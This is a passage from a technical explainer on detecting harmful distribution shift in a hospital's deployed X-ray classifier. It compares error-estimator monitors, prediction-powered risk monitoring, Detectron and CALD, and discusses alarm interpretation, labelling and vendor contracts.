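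The hospital then starts to use portable machines for routine patients too, and the portable machines' share of X-rays rises to 60%. The predicted error rate rises to 14% while the true rate stays at 8%. If instead the share of seriously ill patients doubles to 40%, but the additional ones go to the fixed machines, the true error rate rises to 11% while the prediction stays at 8%.

The team should therefore repeat this check on the labelled shifts, without refitting, and compare the predicted and actual error rates. If the rates agree across many kinds of shift, the team can monitor the predicted error rate instead of the distance between embeddings.

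### Tests that estimate the error rate

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) built a monitor of this kind. It needs labelled reference data, but it doesn't need labels for live cases or access to the deployed model's internals. In their experiment on photographs of faces, the error estimator was a separate ResNet-50 trained on the images themselves. A hospital could train an error estimator on stored embeddings instead.

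Error estimators are often inaccurate, so the monitor uses the estimates only to separate high-error cases from the rest. On labelled data, the team chooses one cut-off for the true error and another for the estimated error, so that the monitor flags as many high-error cases as possible while at most 20% of the flagged cases have a low true error. During live use, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags, subtracts the share of reference cases it flagged wrongly, and allows a margin for sampling noise. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the share of high-error cases in the reference data.

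Suppose 12% of reference cases have a high error. The estimator correctly flags 8% of all reference cases and falsely flags another 2%. If it later flags 25% of live cases, the monitor subtracts the 2% for false flags, which gives an estimate that at least 23% have a high error, before the margin for noise, and raises an alarm.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, provided that wrongly flagged cases don't become more common. That assumption is the method's weak point, because a new scanner could make the estimator flag easy images. The 25% might then consist of the same 8 points of high-error cases and 17 points of easy ones. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time, although most violations were small, often less than one percentage point.

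In simulated shifts on four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same method found harmful when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors without the cut-offs detected 67% of these shifts, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data from different states and years, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

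These figures come from the more sensitive of two versions, whose guarantee covers only a rise in the high-error cases that the estimator flags. The stricter version's guarantee covers a rise in all high-error cases, but it detected no shifts in one of the four datasets. These experiments did not compare either version with an MMD or softmax test, and the imitation that Badea and colleagues tried on chest X-rays was weak, so a hospital would have to include the method in its own trial.

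If the hospital can label a few live cases, it can correct the estimates instead of assuming that they remain valid. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this with a second model that supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled cases. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\widehat{R} = \underbrace{\text{provisional error rate}}_{\text{unlabelled cases}} + \underbrace{\text{true error rate} - \text{provisional error rate}}_{\text{labelled cases}}.$$

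Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the provisional labels on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 X-rays with correct labels, it disagrees with the provisional labels on 10% and with the correct labels on 15%. The provisional labels appear to understate the error rate by five percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 17%. The method then compares confidence bounds on the live and reference error rates, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

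The false-alarm guarantee holds for any kind of shift, no matter how bad the provisional labels are. Poor labels only make the estimate noisier, and the method gives them less weight when they have been unhelpful in the past. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the live ones. If doctors confirm diagnoses mainly for patients the classifier flagged, the correction will be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues monitored an image classifier while they gradually added noise to its images. Each step used one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only the labelled images, raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

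The unlabelled images shortened the delay by about a fifth. When the deployed model was a language model that answered questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a looser limit than many hospitals would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The experiments included no two-sample tests, so they don't show whether an encoder test would have raised an alarm earlier.

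All of these monitors track the average risk since monitoring began, so they respond slowly to a late failure. If the error rate is 8% for 300 days and then jumps to 17%, the average doesn't pass 10% for another 86 days, even if the hospital learns of every error immediately. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe avoiding this delay by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The hospital can then no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, and has to consider the average time until one occurs instead.

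### Tests that retrain the deployed model

A team can also use the deployed model's training procedure to test whether the reference data determine the model's answers on new cases. If another classifier can do equally well on the reference data but answer the new cases differently, the reference data give little reason to trust the deployed model's answers on those cases.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use this idea in a test called Detectron. Its inputs are the deployed model, its labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled live cases. The team trains a new classifier of the same type to predict the correct labels on the training data but to disagree with the deployed model on the live batch. For a case that the deployed model assigns to class $\hat y$, the disagreement loss is

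$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y} \log d_c(x),$$

where $d_c(x)$ is the new classifier's probability for class $c$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the deployed model predicts pneumonia. If the new classifier gives pneumonia 90% and the other two classes 5% each, the loss is 3.0. If it gives pneumonia 10% and the others 45% each, the loss falls to 0.8.

The training data take priority. With 50 live cases, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one training case. Training also stops if accuracy on unseen reference data falls by more than five points. The team trains up to five classifiers in turn, each for the live cases on which the earlier ones failed to give a different answer. To set the threshold, the team repeats the procedure on 100 batches of fresh reference data and takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement rates. A second version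 uses the uncertainty of the classifiers' averaged probabilities instead of the disagreement rate.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), on a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and on heart-disease records from different countries. These are the detection rates for the second version and three ordinary tests:

| Test | Tissue, 10 cases | Tissue, 50 cases | CIFAR-10, 50 cases | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 cases |
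|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 92% | 45% | 100% |
| Softmax test | 16% | 87% | 12% | 13% | 46% |
| MMD, trained kernel | 42% | 69% | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 59% | 4% | 15% | 98% |

Detectron's lead with ten tissue images is very large. On the heart-disease data, part of its lead over the softmax and MMD tests may come from the choice of model, since Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees while the softmax and MMD tests used a small neural network. The MMD test also had to learn its kernel from the small samples, so the comparison gives little evidence about how a frozen encoder would perform.

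All three shifts substantially lowered the deployed model's accuracy, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive but not that it ignores benign shifts. Its calibration limits false alarms only when the live data come from the reference distribution. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large excess of disagreement implies covariate shift, but not that the shift is harmful. The theorem also requires live cases that were not used in training, whereas the practical test measures disagreement on the same live cases it trained on, to avoid splitting a small batch.

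Amoukou and colleagues draw an example in which the inputs move sideways and a perfect classifier remains perfect. Another classifier fits the original data equally well but curves away in the new region, so it disagrees with the first and triggers an alarm. In their comparison on health-survey data with 8,593 live cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts but 60% of its alarms were false, compared with 74% and 4% for their own method.

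That comparison may be unfair to Detectron. It raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 trials with 1,000 cases, before any shift began. A correctly calibrated test would have raised one in about 85 trials, so something in the set-up probably made the reference and live data differ from the start.

Detectron needs the training data and the ability to retrain the model, which usually only the vendor has. Setting the threshold can take up to 500 short training runs, though the vendor can do these in advance. Training the classifiers for too long also ruins the test, because they eventually learn to disagree on every case, shifted or not.

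Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks for tabular data. Their monitor, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), is the one that raised alarms over several benign shifts in the examples above. It retrains the model's final layers for 50 steps to contradict the original predictions on an unlabelled live batch while still fitting a labelled reference set (the anchor). It then compares the final loss on the anchor with the losses from 50 earlier runs on unshifted batches, and raises an alarm if the new loss is among the lowest 5%.

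A low loss indicates a shift because of how the two goals interact. If $a$ is the gradient of the anchor loss, $b$ the gradient of the disagreement loss and $\eta$ the step size, one small step changes the anchor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\lVert a\rVert^2 - \eta\, a^\top b.$$

On familiar cases, training has to undo predictions that are mostly confident and correct, which conflicts with fitting the anchor. The product $a^\top b$ is then negative, so the anchor loss falls more slowly or rises. On unfamiliar cases, the two goals conflict less, and the anchor loss falls further.

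With 50 calibration runs, the probability of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7%. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, but Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate for each dataset in their main results. They report that a fixed rate gives similar average detection. They also prove that the anchor loss is lower when the shift is severe enough, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met that condition.

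Their experiment on seven benign and seven harmful shifts resembles the labelled-shift trial. Averaging the results over each group gives these alarm rates:

| Test | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Softmax test | 88% | 53% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

CALD was tested on two prior-fitted networks, TabICL and TabPFN. On TabICL, it clearly beat the MMD test, which raised nearly as many alarms over benign shifts as over harmful ones. Its advantage over the softmax test, which monitors the model's highest class probability, was much smaller, at 12 points on benign shifts and none on harmful ones. On TabPFN, CALD did worse than the softmax test on harmful shifts and no better on benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabPFN's smaller final layers limit the method.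 None of the tests in the table used an external encoder.

### Responding to each pattern of alarms

The results of a labelled-shift trial also help the team to interpret combinations of alarms. Take the invented trial above, and suppose that in 100 weeks there are 94 with no shift and one with each of the six shifts. If the two tests' alarms are independent within each condition, the expected numbers are:

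| Alarms | Weeks | Harmful weeks | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Softmax only | 6.3 | 1.3 | 20% |
| Both | 1.7 | 0.9 | 55% |
| Neither | 85.6 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

Another hospital's figures could be very different, and the responses below are a matter of reasoning, since no experiment has compared them.

An alarm from the encoder alone justifies investigating the images, but not withdrawing or retraining the classifier. Staff can check whether a scanner, an imaging protocol or the mix of patients has changed, and label a random sample of recent X-rays. They shouldn't dismiss the alarm, because a classifier that gives unfamiliar images the same outputs as familiar ones may be failing on them.

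When only the softmax test raises an alarm, the first step is to send stored images through the live product and compare the outputs with the earlier outputs for the same images. This needs no labels and can reveal a software fault within a day. If the outputs match, staff can look for evidence of an outbreak, such as laboratory test results, before they label a sample. They shouldn't adjust the probabilities for a higher prevalence based on the alarm alone, since the images may have changed rather than the prevalence.

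When both tests raise an alarm, labelling is urgent. If missed diagnoses are dangerous, doctors can stop relying on the classifier until the labels arrive. A fall in the model's confidence, the signal Guan and Zhou propose, is another reason to hurry. But in the example, nearly half of the weeks when both tests raise an alarm are harmless, so two alarms don't prove that the classifier has failed.

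If neither test raises an alarm, staff can continue as usual, including routine labelling. The 0.7% is low mainly because most weeks have no shift. Of the three harmful weeks in the example, an average of 0.6 pass without an alarm, mostly because neither test detects small nodules well.

### Why delayed labels are still needed

The team needs labels to find out whether an alarm was about a harmful shift, and to detect when images stay the same but their correct diagnoses change. With labels, the team can also add new shifts to the trial to check whether its encoder still suits the deployed model after an update.

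The hospital should label a random sample of X-rays every week, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. If it labels only after alarms, it can't discover what the monitor misses. Fifty X-rays a week add up to 650 a quarter. With that many, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a rise to 12%, though a rise to 10% would be borderline.

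Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels in delayed batches. A hospital can also use it with a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, instead of comparing with the reference data. A delay doesn't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, but an alarm in June may concern X-rays from March. The hospital also has to wait for the labels of the whole random sample, because if positive diagnoses come back within days and negative ones take months, the first labels will give a distorted error rate.

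### When the vendor returns only decisions

Without probabilities, the hospital can't predict the logits, and it has to compare decision counts instead of running the softmax test. That comparison misses any change that doesn't alter a decision. For example, if the model's probability of pneumonia falls from 70% to 55% for many patients and the threshold is 50%, the counts stay the same.

The rest of the labelled-shift trial still works, because it needs only images, decisions and correct diagnoses. The hospital can also train an error estimator on the embeddings, using past decisions and diagnoses to identify the errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs only decisions and labels.

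Zhang and colleagues designed their method to work with decisions as well, but the provisional labels then have to come from a different model. If the hospital used the product's own decisions as provisional labels, the provisional error rate would always be zero and the unlabelled images would contribute nothing. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings could supply the provisional labels, and the labelled cases would correct for its mistakes.

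Such a hospital cannot use Detectron or CALD. It could train a substitute to imitate the product's decisions, but the substitute might make different mistakes, so test results from it might not apply to the product. The vendor can run Detectron and CALD itself if the hospital is allowed to share its images. A purchasing contract can also require the vendor to record the probabilities, announce every software change, and provide a test version through which the hospital can run its labelled shifts.
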